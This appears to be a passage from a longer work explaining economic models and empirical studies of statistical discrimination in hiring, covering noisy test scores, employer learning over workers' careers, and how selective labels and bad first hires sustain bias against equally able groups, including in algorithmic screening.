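Edmund Phelps published the standard model in 1972, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, reworked it. An employer wants to know an applicant's true productivity, q, but sees only a score, y, from a test or an interview. The score equals the truth plus a random error, u:

y = q + u.

Productivity follows a bell curve around the group's mean, μ, and the errors average out to zero. The employer's best estimate of an applicant's productivity is then

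estimate = (1 − γ)μ + γy, where γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u)).

Var stands for variance, a measure of spread, and γ is the reliability of the score for that group, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in productivity. If the test is perfect, γ is 1 and the employer goes by the score alone, while a worthless test has a γ of 0 and the employer can only assume that every applicant is average for their group. Otherwise, the formula gives an estimate between the applicant's score and the group mean, and the estimate is closer to the mean when the score is less reliable.

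Suppose groups A and B both have a mean productivity of 60, the score is more reliable for A, and the employer hires anyone whose estimated productivity is at least 70.

| | Group A (γ = 0.8) | Group B (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for a score of 75 | 72 | 67.5 |
| Estimate for a score of 45 | 48 | 52.5 |
| Score needed to get the job | 72.5 | 80 |
| Share of applicants who get the job | 13.2% | 7.9% |
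| Chance of the job for someone whose true productivity is 75 | 69% | 31% |

An applicant with a score of 75 gets the job if they are from A but not if they are from B. The last two rows are based on a standard deviation in productivity of 10 in both groups, so 15.9% of each group has a true productivity of 70 or more. Although the groups are equally able, the adverse impact ratio is 0.60, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80, and a capable applicant from B is less than half as likely to get the job as one from A.

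The employer has made no error that it could fix with the information it has. Its estimates are calibrated for both groups, and the last person it hires from each has an expected productivity of 70. The hiring is unbiased by Cowgill and Tucker's definition, which compares productivity at the margin.

The effect reverses for low scorers, so an applicant from B who scores 45 gets a higher estimate than one from A with the same score. If the employer hired everybody and paid each person their estimated worth, the two groups would earn the same on average. Aigner and Cain therefore argued that an unreliable score does not by itself amount to discrimination between groups. It becomes discrimination when the employer hires only from the top of the range. If the bar were 50 instead of 70, 87% of A and 92% of B would get in. Noise hurts a group most when places are scarce, and may help it when an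 operator rejects only the worst risks.

Aigner and Cain also considered an employer who dislikes uncertainty and marks down the group whose productivity is harder to predict. They doubted that this penalty could explain pay gaps of 10 to 30%, since large firms can spread the risk over many workers and less cautious employers would bid for the underpaid workers. An operator that screens thousands of people has little reason to worry about uncertainty in any one case, so the high bar is more relevant here.

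According to Aigner and Cain, Phelps mostly assumed that scores are less noisy for minority workers. Later writers often credit him with the opposite assumption, which Aigner and Cain adopted because of evidence such as a 1973 review that found the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students. That evidence is old and concerns one test. Reliability varies by score and group, so an operator has to measure it for its own system.

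### When the groups differ on average

Now suppose the score is equally reliable for both groups, with γ = 0.8, but B's mean productivity is 50, 10 points below A's. At any score, the estimate for an applicant from B is lower by (1 − γ) times the difference in means, or 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. A score of 74 gives an estimate of 71.2 for an applicant from A and 69.2 for one from B, so only the applicant from A is hired. Someone from A whose true productivity is 75 has a 69% chance of being hired, compared with 50% for an equally productive person from B.

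An employer that ignored the difference in means would discard information. Aigner and Cain did not count using that information as economic discrimination by the employer, because each group's average pay matches its average productivity. They attributed the injustice to earlier inequality in schooling and training. But they found the effect on equally able individuals "profoundly disturbing", and added that paying people by their expected productivity is not necessarily good social policy. The effect shrinks as measurement improves, and at γ = 1 the group mean drops out of the formula.

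### Beliefs that produce their own evidence

Both versions of the model take the groups' productivity as given. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1973 that if workers choose how much to invest in their skills, an employer's low opinion of a group can become self-fulfilling. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, developed this idea for employers who pay equally for equal work but decide who gets the better job.

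In their model, workers first decide whether to pay for training. Employers then see each worker's group and test result, but not whether the worker trained. In a simple version, the test result can be pass, fail or unclear. Suppose 60% of trained workers pass and 40% get an unclear result, while 80% of untrained workers fail and 20% get an unclear result. The better job is worth $10,000 to a worker, and the cost of training is spread evenly across workers from $0 to $10,000. An employer gains $1,000 by giving the job to a trained worker and loses $5,000 by giving it to an untrained one. Everyone who passes gets the job and nobody who fails does, so the outcome depends on what employers do with unclear results.

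| | Employers accept unclear results | Employers reject unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 60% |
| Chance of the job without training | 20% | 0% |
| Workers who train | 80% | 60% |
| Share of unclear results that come from trained workers | 89% | 75% |
| Employer's expected gain from accepting one | $333 | −$500 |
| Employer's profit per worker | $600 | $360 |

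When employers accept unclear results, training raises a worker's chance of the job by 80 percentage points. That is worth $8,000, so the 80% of workers whose training costs less than that will train, which is enough to make accepting unclear results profitable. When employers reject unclear results, training is worth only $6,000, so fewer workers train and rejecting unclear results becomes the profitable choice. Employers can therefore accept unclear results from group A and reject them from group B, and their experience will confirm both policies, even though the groups started out identical.

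The harsher policy leaves everyone worse off, including employers, who earn $360 per worker when they could earn $600. But no single employer can profit by dropping it. Workers train before they know which firm will consider them, so a firm that starts accepting B workers with unclear results loses $500 on each one and has almost no effect on how many people train.

A developer whose software serves many employers has more influence than any one of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani and Bana, 2026) examines 4 million job applications screened by a single vendor's algorithms. About 26% of the applications from Black applicants, and 15% of those from Asian applicants, went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on that group by US standards. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than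 chance would produce. These figures suggest that a large developer could change what a group expects from the job market, though they don't show that anyone trained less as a result of the screening. But the developer's clients would have to bear losses on candidates whose qualifications were unclear until enough people responded by training more, and a client could leave for a rival in the meantime.

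Coate and Loury found that requiring employers to promote both groups at the same rate eliminates the stereotype in some conditions and can make it worse in others. In the example above, if B made up less than about 6% of the workforce, the most profitable way for employers to comply would be to treat A as before and lower the standard for B, giving the job to three-quarters of the B workers who failed the test. Training would then raise a B worker's chance of the job only from 80% to 100%, and the share of B workers who trained would fall from 60% to 20%.

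Laboratory subjects have behaved better than the theory predicts. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the good outcome but not the bad one, because their subjects invested more than predicted. They attribute the extra investment to a certainty effect, the extra weight people give to a sure result. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, induced statistical discrimination between subjects playing firms and workers, then paid firms a subsidy for hiring from the disadvantaged group. Subsidies of different sizes and durations all came close to ending the discrimination while they lasted. The trap can therefore be created in a laboratory, but the perverse response to equal promotion rates may be rarer than the theory implies. Neither experiment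 tested how people respond to a trained screening system over the years in which they choose courses and careers.

### A learned rule in the employer's place

The same thing can happen with a trained system that its operator regularly updates, even if no one holds a belief about a group. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) models an institution that keeps revising its decision rule to maximise its own benefit, while people decide whether to invest based on what members of their group can expect to gain. The process can settle into outcomes that are worse for one group, either because the groups differ or because no available rule separates qualified from unqualified people perfectly.

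Liu and colleagues compared two remedies. A separate rule for each group gives the best outcome if a perfect rule exists for each, but otherwise its effects can depend on where the process starts. Subsidising investment produces better outcomes for the disadvantaged group even without a perfect rule. Coate and Loury similarly concluded that rewarding workers directly is more reliable than pressing employers to promote them. But an operator has little reason to pay for training that its competitors' future employees will also use.

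The gap can grow even if applicants do not change their behaviour. In Baek and Makhdoumi's *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, a firm judges a group more accurately when it has recently hired more people from it, as a system does when its developer retrains it on new records. In the earlier formula, fewer hires mean more noise and a lower γ, which raises the required score and reduces hiring further. If the initial noise is above a critical level, the group's hiring rate falls to zero; otherwise, it settles at a positive rate. A firm can therefore stop hiring from one group while still hiring from an equally skilled group that started with slightly less noise. Small groups need more accurate initial assessments to avoid this because they supply fewer hires to learn from.

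Baek and Makhdoumi found the same split when they simulated a hiring system that learned to predict skill from applicants' features, and when they let applicants improve their skills through effort. The result depends on old data losing its value. In other models, a firm keeps everything it has learned, so it learns as much from hiring one person in each of a hundred rounds as from hiring a hundred at once. In Baek and Makhdoumi's model, hiring one person per round may have no lasting effect, because old data can lose its value as fast as the firm gathers new data. A short, large increase in hiring from the group can push the noise below the critical level, after which the firm keeps hiring from the group because it benefits from doing so.

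### Systems that never see the group

Deleting race, sex or nationality from the data may not remove their influence on the estimate, though operators often cite the deletion as a safeguard. Group membership affects the estimate through the group's mean and the reliability of the score, and other features can carry information about both.

In the earlier example, groups A and B have mean productivity of 60 and 50. If the groups are equal in size, and nine in ten members of A live in the north of a city and nine in ten members of B in the south, the average productivity of northern applicants is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59, and that of southern applicants is 51. Among people with the same score, northerners will be more productive on average, so a system trained on scores and addresses but not groups will predict higher productivity for them. The best straight-line prediction for a score of 74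 is 71.2 for a northerner and 69.7 for a southerner, so the southerner misses the bar of 70. This gap of 1.5 points is three-quarters of the 2-point gap produced by a system that uses group membership directly. Using addresses also penalises members of A who live in the south.

Reliability works in a similar way. A lender's system might learn to give less weight to scores based on short credit histories, which could be more common among young people and recent immigrants. If no feature indicated group membership, the system would have to apply the same cutoff to everyone. In the example with equal means, a common cutoff of 75 would admit 9% of A and 14% of B, because noise spreads B's scores more widely and so puts more of them above the cutoff by chance. The disparity against B therefore arises only if the system can tell the groups apart, directly or through other features. Since telling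 them apart improves prediction, a system trained to predict as accurately as possible will tend to do it.

Cowgill and Tucker argue that whether an algorithm uses sensitive variables does not determine whether it perpetuates bias, and that regulators should look at outcomes rather than inputs. The British benefits department's fraud model, which does not use nationality as a risk factor, may be an example.

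### Why profit does not reward correction

In these cases the disparity helps predict the operator's target, so removing it makes decisions worse by the operator's own standard, and V in the correction condition is negative. In the first example, the groups are equally able but B's scores are noisier. To hire B at A's rate of 13.2%, the employer would have to lower its bar for B from an estimate of 70 to 67.9. If each hire is worth their productivity minus 70, the employer's gain from B falls by a little under a quarter. Its gain from both groups together falls by 7% if they are equal in size.

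The loss is modest because the additional hires fall just short of the bar, but measuring the disparity more carefully would not remove that loss. An audit of this employer would find an adverse impact ratio of 0.60 and calibrated scores for both groups. The employer could accept every figure and still profit from keeping the system, unless pL and R were large enough.

### Where the argument can fail

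The argument depends on the target being an accurate record of productivity. Aigner and Cain noted that if a test understates one group's ability by a constant amount, the bias does no harm, because an employer can add the missing points back. But it can do this only if it later observes how productive people really are. If the performance record itself is biased, for instance because managers rate equally good workers from B five points lower, the employer has nothing to check it against. The trainer will treat the five points as a real difference in productivity. The record is then a bad proxy for productivity, as spending was for illness, and the operator may believe that V is negative when it is positive.

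*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes a field experiment in which a large company trained an algorithm to predict which software engineering candidates would pass its interviews, a target that includes whatever prejudices the interviewers have. The paper argues that if human decisions are noisy enough, a system trained on them can overcome some of their bias, including bias in how people grade the outcomes. Removing all of the bias would require extreme conditions, and a partial reduction is more plausible.

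A second weakness is that an accurate estimate of a group's productivity may reflect a difference that employers caused. In Coate and Loury's model, employers correctly observe that fewer members of B have trained, but they are wrong if they attribute this to the group's nature, because their own standards caused it. Cowgill and Tucker also accept that perfectly accurate predictions can be self-fulfilling. V is still negative for a single employer, because it cannot change what the whole group expects. In the earlier example, though, each employer would gain $240 per worker if all of them moved to the better standard.

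It is also risky to call statistical discrimination "accurate" too readily. The economist William Spriggs gave it as an example of how racism enters modern economic theory, and some researchers think the concept excuses racist attitudes, as Quartz reported. The mathematics still holds whenever the employer's estimates are right, but given this objection, the operator should have to show that they are. Aigner and Cain were themselves sceptical that such models explain much discrimination in competitive labour markets. For example, they knew of no data supporting the noisy-test model's prediction that low-scoring Black workers earn more than white workers with the same scores.

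Finally, the model holds the quality of the score fixed, but an operator can often improve it. Suppose the employer in the first example finds a better test for B that raises γ from 0.5 to 0.8. B's hiring rate rises from 7.9% to 13.2%, the same as A's, and the employer's gain from B more than doubles because it now recognises good applicants it used to reject. Aigner and Cain expected that a large penalty for one group would create a market for such tests, similar to the tests employers already had in foreign workers' own languages.

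Whether an operator pays for the better test depends on how many people would take it. In the example, the improvement is worth about 0.34 points of productivity per applicant from B. If a point is worth $1,000 to the employer, testing 1,000 applicants from B would bring in an extra $341,000, which would more than cover a test that costs $100,000 to develop. Testing 50 would bring in only about $17,000, so the employer would keep the noisy score.

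## What employers learn about the workers they hire

An employer that keeps using a noisy screening score can still replace its first guess about each person it hires with a record of their work over months and years. If this happens quickly, an underestimated employee will soon earn what their work is worth, and statistical discrimination will do limited damage to anyone who gets the job. Economists have tested this idea since the 1990s with surveys that follow the same people's wages for many years.

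### Ability that employers cannot see at first

Farber and Gibbons (1996), in *Learning and Wage Dynamics*, set out the standard model of employer learning. Employers first estimate a worker's ability from traits they can see, such as years of schooling. They then revise that estimate as they observe the worker's performance, which is a noisy measure of ability. All employers see the same record and compete for workers, so a worker's wage always equals their expected productivity.

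In this model, the reward for an extra year of schooling stays the same as workers gain experience. If employers judge each level of schooling correctly on average, graduates will turn out to be about as productive as expected. But traits that predict ability but that employers cannot see, such as the score on a test taken for a survey, become more closely related to wages with experience. Individual wages should also move unpredictably around the usual rise with experience, because they already reflect any change employers can foresee.

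The survey data broadly agreed with the model, although Farber and Gibbons rejected the strictest form of the claim about unpredictable wages. In a 1991 version of the paper, they concluded that a combination of learning and on-the-job training was more plausible than either explanation alone.

A steady reward for schooling does not reveal whether employers treat schooling as a clue to ability. They might instead be paying for something that tends to go with schooling, which they notice at interview and the researcher never sees. Altonji and Pierret (2001), in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, found a way to separate these explanations. Let s be years of schooling, z a trait that the researcher can see but employers cannot, and t years of experience. The researcher estimates

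log wage = b_s(t) × s + b_z(t) × z + h(t),

where h(t) is the rise in pay with experience that all workers share. The coefficients b_s and b_z measure how much schooling and the hidden trait add to pay, and both may change with experience. If employers use schooling as a clue and then learn, b_z rises, b_s falls, and

change in b_s = −k × change in b_z,

where k is the regression coefficient of z on s, or how much more of the hidden trait people have, on average, for each extra year of schooling. At first, schooling gets credit for the ability that tends to come with it. As employers discover who is able, they reward ability directly and schooling loses that credit.

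For example, suppose that a year of school adds 5% to a worker's productivity and that one standard deviation of ability adds 15%. People with an extra year of school have 0.2 standard deviations more ability on average, so k is 0.2. Employers see only schooling at first, so they pay 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 8% more for each year of it. How quickly this changes depends on how noisy performance is. An earlier version of the paper, Altonji and Pierret (1997), gives a simple formula for the case where the noise in one year is unrelated to the noise in the next. The share of their initial ignorance that employers have removed after t years is

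θ(t) = t / (t + N),

where N is the variance of the noise in a year's performance divided by the variance of what employers did not know at the start. The table assumes that N is 3.

| Years of experience | θ | Extra pay for one standard deviation of ability | Extra pay for one year of schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 3.75% | 7.25% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 11.25% | 5.75% |
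| 27 | 0.90 | 13.5% | 5.3% |

After nine years, the reward for ability has risen by 11.25 percentage points and the reward for schooling has fallen by one-fifth as much, or 2.25 points. A researcher who left ability out of the equation would find a reward of 8% per year of schooling in every row, and could wrongly conclude that employers had learned nothing. In terms of the Phelps model, each year of performance makes the employer's information more reliable.

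### Testing the model on young men's wages

Altonji and Pierret applied the test to the NLSY79, a US survey of people born between 1957 and 1964. Their sample contained 21,058 observations of hourly pay for 2,976 Black and white men with at least eight years of schooling. They used three hidden traits: the man's score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), a test of cognitive skills that participants took for the survey; his father's education; and the wage of an older sibling. The last two may reflect abilities that run in families, and employers are unlikely to know them.

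A man who scored one standard deviation higher on the Armed Forces Qualification Test than others with the same schooling earned no more than they did at the start of his career. After ten years he earned about 7% more (a coefficient of 0.0692). Over the same period, the increase in earnings associated with an extra year of schooling fell from about 8% to 6% (coefficients of 0.0829 and 0.0595).

The next table shows how much the schooling coefficient changed over ten years. The model predicts a lower number in the second column, where the reward for the hidden trait can vary with experience, than in the first, where it cannot.

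| Hidden trait | Change in schooling coefficient, fixed reward for trait | Change in schooling coefficient, varying reward for trait |
|---|---|---|
| AFQT score | −0.0032 | −0.0234 |
| Sibling's wage | +0.0107 | +0.0012 |
| Father's education | +0.0023 | −0.0029 |
| All three | +0.0005 | −0.0269 |

The number drops every time, as predicted, but the estimates are imprecise. The fall of 0.0234 is just under twice its standard error, and none of the results for father's education is statistically significant. A sibling's wage had no clear relationship with a man's starting pay, but after ten years a man whose sibling earned 10% more earned about 1.5% more himself.

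Altonji and Pierret also compared the fall in the schooling coefficient with the model's prediction. With all three traits, the model predicted a fall of 0.0021 a year for white men, and the actual fall was 0.0020. For Black men, the predicted fall was 0.0042 and the actual fall was 0.0049.

Training could explain part of this pattern even if employers knew workers' ability from the start, because the reward for ability will grow if employers train their more able workers. But educated workers generally get more training too, so the reward for schooling should also grow, and it fell. When Altonji and Pierret added measures of training, the growth in the reward for AFQT scores shrank by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that employer learning and training both matter but could not say how much each contributes, partly because employers may choose whom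 to train based on what they have learned about their workers.

### Does the same hold for race?

Employers can see race, so they could use it as they use schooling, as a clue to productivity. An employer that did this would pay Black workers less at the start, and the gap between equally able workers would narrow as the employer learned about individuals. If employers obeyed the law and ignored race, it would be related to pay in the same way as a trait they couldn't see when hiring. The gap would be smaller at the start, and it would widen over time if Black workers had, on average, less of the skills that employers discover later, for example because of worse schools.

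Altonji and Pierret found almost no earnings gap at the start of careers between Black and white men with the same schooling and AFQT scores. Ten years later, Black men earned about 12% less. In the version of the model with all three hidden traits, the gap was predicted to narrow by 0.0088 a year if employers had made full use of race, but it widened by 0.0086 a year. Altonji and Pierret inferred that employers were not using race as information, "or at least not fully".

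The estimate of the starting gap has a margin of error of about 12% in either direction, which is too wide to settle the matter. The gap would also widen if prejudice were stronger in senior jobs, or if Black workers had less access to mentors and training. Altonji and Pierret raised these possibilities and asked readers to treat the race results cautiously.

Their sample also mixed men with very different amounts of schooling. *Beyond Signaling and Human Capital* (Arcidiacono, Bayer and Hizmo, 2010) used later waves of the same survey and separated men with exactly a high-school education from men with exactly a college degree. The changes in the table are over ten years of experience.

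| Effect on log wages | High-school graduates | College graduates |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of AFQT, at entry | 0.0060 | 0.1485 |
| Change in that effect | +0.1261 | +0.0122 |
| Being Black, at entry | −0.0628 | +0.1098 |
| Change in that effect | −0.0358 | −0.1304 |

Employers paid college graduates for their ability immediately and had little left to learn about it. High-school graduates' pay did not reflect their ability at first, and came to do so slowly. A college graduate's CV usually lists grades, subject, test scores and college. Arcidiacono and colleagues measured ability by scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT). Among people who had attended college and whose entrance test scores were available, they found that those scores, subject and years of study explained 70% of the variation in AFQT scores.

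The racial wage gap also differed between high-school and college graduates. Black high-school graduates started on about 6% less than white high-school graduates with the same AFQT scores, as one would expect if employers used race to estimate ability they could not observe. Among college graduates, Black men started on about 11% more than white men with the same scores. That premium is less certain, and came mainly from a small number of Black graduates with very high scores.

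However, the gap among high-school graduates did not narrow as employers learned. Arcidiacono and colleagues suggest that ability matters more in the jobs people reach later, so each mistake costs the worker more even though employers rely less on race. They estimate that one standard deviation of AFQT raises productivity by 6% at entry and 24% after twelve years, while the weight that employers put on the racial average falls from 1.0 to 0.4. Average AFQT scores among high-school graduates differ by 1.09 standard deviations between the races, so the implied gap grows from 1.0 × 6 × 1.09 = 6.5% to 0.4 × 24 × 1.09 = 10.5%.

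This explanation assumes that the widening gap comes entirely from statistical discrimination. Arcidiacono and colleagues acknowledge that growing prejudice or unequal training could produce the same pattern. Their results still undermine the reassuring reading of the earlier study, because a starting gap near zero across all workers can hide a penalty for those employers know least about.

### How long a wrong estimate lasts

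*The Speed of Employer Learning* (Lange, 2007) was the first paper to estimate how fast employers learn, and found that their initial errors halve within three years. *Approaches to Learn about Employer Learning* (Ablay and Lange, 2022) repeated the estimate with more years of data and two other groups. Researchers can measure the speed from either the rising reward for a test score or the falling reward for schooling.

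| Group | Years to halve errors, from test scores | Years to halve errors, from schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Americans born 1957–64 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Americans born 1980–84 | 7.8 | 15.5 |
| Norwegian men born 1950–80 | 6.9 | 1.1 |

The two methods measure the same learning, so they would agree if the model were exactly right. They agree only for the first group, which makes the three-year estimate less certain than it looks. Bauer and Haisken-DeNew's *Employer Learning and the Returns to Schooling* repeated the American tests on German workers as a whole and found no evidence of employer learning.

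Workers whom employers underestimate lose substantial pay even when employers learn quickly. Suppose employers underestimate a worker by 10% at the start and their errors halve in three years. Over the first ten years, the worker loses a total of about 48% of one year's pay. If the errors take 7.8 years to halve, the loss is about 67%.

Employers may never fully correct their errors about how productive a worker is. Kahn and Lange (2014), in *Employer Learning, Productivity, and the Earnings Distribution*, used data on both performance and pay and found that each worker's productivity keeps changing in its own way. Employers therefore have to keep learning, and wages differ significantly from productivity at every level of experience.

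### Employers that do not share what they know

The estimates of how quickly employers learn also assume that every employer sees the same record. Ablay and Lange call this a strong assumption, but models without it are much harder to use. In practice, a worker's current employer sees their work every day, while a rival has a CV and an interview. If a new employer learns nothing from earlier jobs, a worker from a group that employers underrate faces the same penalty every time they change jobs.

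In *Testing for Asymmetric Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, Ge, Moro and Zhu (2018) tested whether what an employer learns about a worker stays inside the firm by comparing time with the current employer to total time in work. If it does, pay should track ability more closely the longer a worker stays with that employer, and they found this for NLSY79 workers without a college education. Black workers in this group also started at lower pay and changed jobs less often than white workers with the same AFQT scores, as one would expect if they had to prove their ability again to each new employer. Neither pattern appeared among college graduates.

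Researchers disagree about whether other employers learn as much about a worker as the current one does. According to Ge and colleagues' account of earlier work, Uta Schönberg found that what employers learned about white men was mostly common to all employers, while Joshua Pinkston and Lisa Kahn found that current employers had an advantage. The answer affects how much a good record at one firm helps a worker who has to pass another firm's screening system.

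Employers may also monitor some workers more closely than others, and *The Boss is Watching* (Cavounidis, Lang and Weinstein, 2024) explains how this practice can sustain itself. If employers monitor Black workers more, a Black applicant is more likely to have lost their last job after being monitored, so the next employer expects less of them and monitors them more too. Consistent with the theory, Black workers were initially laid off at higher rates than other workers, and the rates converged as workers gained seniority. A screening system that uses layoff records to predict how long people will stay in a job could therefore rate Black applicants as a worse risk, although part of the difference would come from how closely managers had watched Black workers.

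### Applicants whom no employer gets to observe

Nearly all this evidence concerns the wages of people who already have jobs. Altonji and Pierret write, "We do not address the issue of discrimination in employment", and expect that hiring discrimination would also affect the wage patterns they measured. Arcidiacono and colleagues do not model hiring either, but one of their checks suggests how much wage data can miss. When they assigned a very low wage to men without work and compared medians, the starting wage gap between Black and white male high-school graduates with the same AFQT scores was about 12%, roughly double their main estimate. They consider this method crude, and people can be out of work for reasons other than discrimination.

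In the formula for learning, t is the number of years employers have watched someone work. For an applicant whom every employer rejects, t stays at zero and so does θ. In the earlier example of two equally able groups with different scores, 69% of the applicants from group B with a true productivity of 75 did not get the job. Faster learning would raise the pay of those who were hired, but it would not help the applicants that firm rejected. Some of them would find work elsewhere and build a record there, though this is harder when many employers use the same developer's software, as Bommasani and Bana found.

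Learning about employees does not necessarily change the rule for screening applicants. In Altonji and Pierret's model, employers know from the start how ability relates to schooling on average, and learn only how each person differs from that average. The next applicant with the same schooling therefore gets the same estimate. Similarly, a lender can offer a better rate to a customer who has repaid a loan while its screening system still rejects new applicants who look just as that customer did when first applying. Experience can also change the rule for the worse. *Learning to Discriminate on the Job* (Benson and Lepage, 2025) found this among managers at a large American retailer.

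Information about individual workers is most valuable to those whose group the employer has misjudged. Suppose an employer believes that a group's mean productivity is 50 when it is really 60. If the employer uses a score with reliability 0.5, it underestimates members of the group by 5 points on average. With reliability 0.8, it underestimates them by only 2. *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect in general. Correcting misperceptions through better information never lowers the average pay of an underestimated group or raises that of an overestimated one. Better information also helps employers match workers to tasks, which can raise pay for either group. Employees get this correction as the employer sees their work, but applicants get it only if the employer has the information before deciding whether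 to hire them.

College provides such information early, at the applicant's expense. Arcidiacono and colleagues think this helps explain why Black Americans get more education than white Americans with the same AFQT scores, since a degree lets them escape the penalty they face with only a high-school diploma. A test would be far cheaper than four years of study. Altonji and Pierret estimated that a person who expected to score one standard deviation above average on the AFQT would pay a substantial fraction of a first year's salary to take it. Yet few firms used such tests, and Altonji and Pierret left the reason to further research.

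## Why employers do not learn from the applicants they reject

An employer that hires someone unsuitable usually finds out within months, but it never learns how the people it rejected would have done. Its records therefore show performance only for the people it hired, a problem known as selective labels, and this can make a capable group look incapable.

### What the records leave out

Suppose eight people apply for a job, four from each of two groups. In each group, three of the four would do the job well.

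| Applicant | Group | Would do the job well | Decision | Outcome in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Yes | Hired | Good |
| 2 | A | Yes | Hired | Good |
| 3 | A | No | Hired | Bad |
| 4 | A | Yes | Rejected | Blank |
| 5 | B | No | Hired | Bad |
| 6 | B | Yes | Rejected | Blank |
| 7 | B | Yes | Rejected | Blank |
| 8 | B | Yes | Rejected | Blank |

The employer made six mistakes. It hired two people who did badly and rejected four who would have done well, but only the two bad hires appear in its records. In those records, two out of three hires from A succeed and none from B do, although the groups are equally able.

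A developer that trains a screening system on such records must decide how to treat the blanks. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes two common practices. Some developers train the system to predict the recruiter's decision, which treats every rejection as correct. Others train it to predict who will get the job, but count everyone who never had an interview as a failure. In the example, that would make the success rate 50% for A and leave it at zero for B. The paper cites research by Rambachan and Roth, which found that both practices tend to produce more bias against racial minorities than training only on people whose outcomes the firm observed.

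Selective labels also make an employer's underestimate of a group last longer than an overestimate. An employer that overrates a group hires many people from it and soon sees that they are no better than anyone else, but one that underrates a group hires few or none and has little chance to discover its mistake.

### How one bad hire can stop the learning

Lepage (2024), in *Experience-Based Discrimination*, models a labour market in which employers are unsure how productive one group is and learn about it only by hiring from it. An employer that becomes too optimistic after a good experience hires more people from the group and corrects its mistake, but one that becomes too pessimistic after a bad experience hires fewer, so it learns less and its mistake persists.

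Benson and Lepage give a simple rule for how an employer revises its estimate of the chance that a hire from the group will work out:

new estimate = old estimate + δ × (outcome − old estimate).

The outcome is 1 if the hire works out and 0 if not, and δ measures how strongly the employer reacts to it. Suppose 60% of hires from group B work out, and every employer starts with the correct estimate of 60%. An employer keeps hiring from B while its estimate is at least 55%. If δ is 1/6 for the first hire, a failure lowers the estimate to 50% and a success raises it to 67%.

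Four in ten employers have a bad first hire. They stop hiring from B, and their estimate stays at 50%. The others keep hiring from B, and δ shrinks with each hire, to 1/7 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. An employer that has made 20 hires, 12 of them successful, is back at the correct estimate of 60%.

Just after the first hire, the average estimate across all employers is still 60%, because the optimists balance the pessimists. But only the optimists keep learning. If they all reach the true figure, the average falls to 56%, and it falls further if some of them stop too after a run of bad luck. The bias appears even though no employer started with a low opinion of B.

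Workers from B can still find jobs with employers that think well of them. In *Online Appendix for “Experience-based Discrimination”*, Lepage simulated a market with 10,000 employers, where B made up a quarter of the workers and was as productive as A. Employers' initial beliefs about B were correct on average. The employers that thought most highly of B kept hiring from it and learned how productive its workers were, while the rest continued to underestimate it on average. At first, the least optimistic employers hiring from B paid its workers more than they thought the workers were worth, because they also valued what they would learn about the group. The value of learning faded, and B's wage ended up below A's.

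Lepage also tested the idea on an online work platform, where workers solved letter puzzles. In each of 15 rounds, 297 people playing employers chose whether to hire from group A, which had 150 workers, or group B, which had 50. Employers earned about four cents for each puzzle their worker solved. After their first hire from B, they made an average of 5.3 more hires from that group. Employers whose first hire from B did badly made about 0.6 fewer of these later hires than other employers, while a good first hire raised the number by about 0.7. Another 148 employers received a bonus worth two solved puzzles every time they hired from B, and this cancelled the effect of the first hire.

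The experiment supports the model, but mainly for attentive people. Most people who signed up gave up on the comprehension questions, and Lepage excluded participants who never revised their beliefs or who revised them in the wrong direction. The stakes were also small.

### Bad first hires at an American retailer

Benson and Lepage looked for the same pattern in the records of a large American retailer from 2009 to 2016. The firm had about a million workers in permanent positions and more than 27,000 managers. Their main analysis follows the 7,615 managers who began hiring there during the period, and covers only Black and white workers. When a department had a vacancy, its manager chose from a shortlist that the personnel office drew from a common pool of applicants. Applicants did not apply to a particular manager, so they could not easily avoid one with a bad reputation.

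Benson and Lepage counted a hire as a bad experience if the person quit or lost the job within three months, and as a good one if the person stayed in the position for at least a year. Black and white hires had similar outcomes, with 21% and 19% leaving within three months and 9% and 11% staying at least a year. Whether a new manager's first Black hire left early was therefore largely a matter of luck. Benson and Lepage compared lucky managers with unlucky ones, allowing for differences between stores and over time.

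After a bad first experience with Black hires, the Black share of a manager's new hires was about 14% lower over the next three hiring rounds and about 5% lower over the three after that. Managers hired about every two months, so the effect lasted about a year. A bad first experience with white hires had no comparable effect, and neither did a good first experience with either group.

Benson and Lepage estimate that managers' first experiences alone reduced later Black hiring by 7.3%, or about 1,000 hires a year across the firm. This figure combines several effects and is imprecise: a little under 10% of their simulated estimates show an increase rather than a reduction. The evidence that managers hire fewer Black workers after a bad first experience is stronger.

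Prejudice could produce the same pattern if some managers both avoided hiring Black workers and drove out the few they hired. Benson and Lepage tested this and found that managers who took unusually long to hire their first Black worker, given their location, were no more likely to have a bad experience with that worker. After a bad experience, managers' later Black hires were less likely to leave early, which suggests that the managers had raised their hiring standards. Managers who drove workers out should instead have had repeated bad experiences. The effect of a bad experience also faded with time and was weaker for managers with more experience, whereas a fixed prejudice would not fade.

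These tests make existing prejudice an unlikely explanation for the pattern, but they do not show that the managers were unprejudiced. They also cannot show whether a bad experience lowered a manager's expectations of Black workers or made the manager less willing to work with them.

A colleague's bad experience had almost no effect on whom a manager hired, even though a typical store had four or five department managers who could easily have shared their experiences. The chance that all of a manager's first Black hires would leave within three months was 20–25%. Benson and Lepage calculate that if the managers in a store had pooled their first experiences, the chance of such a result would have been below 1%.

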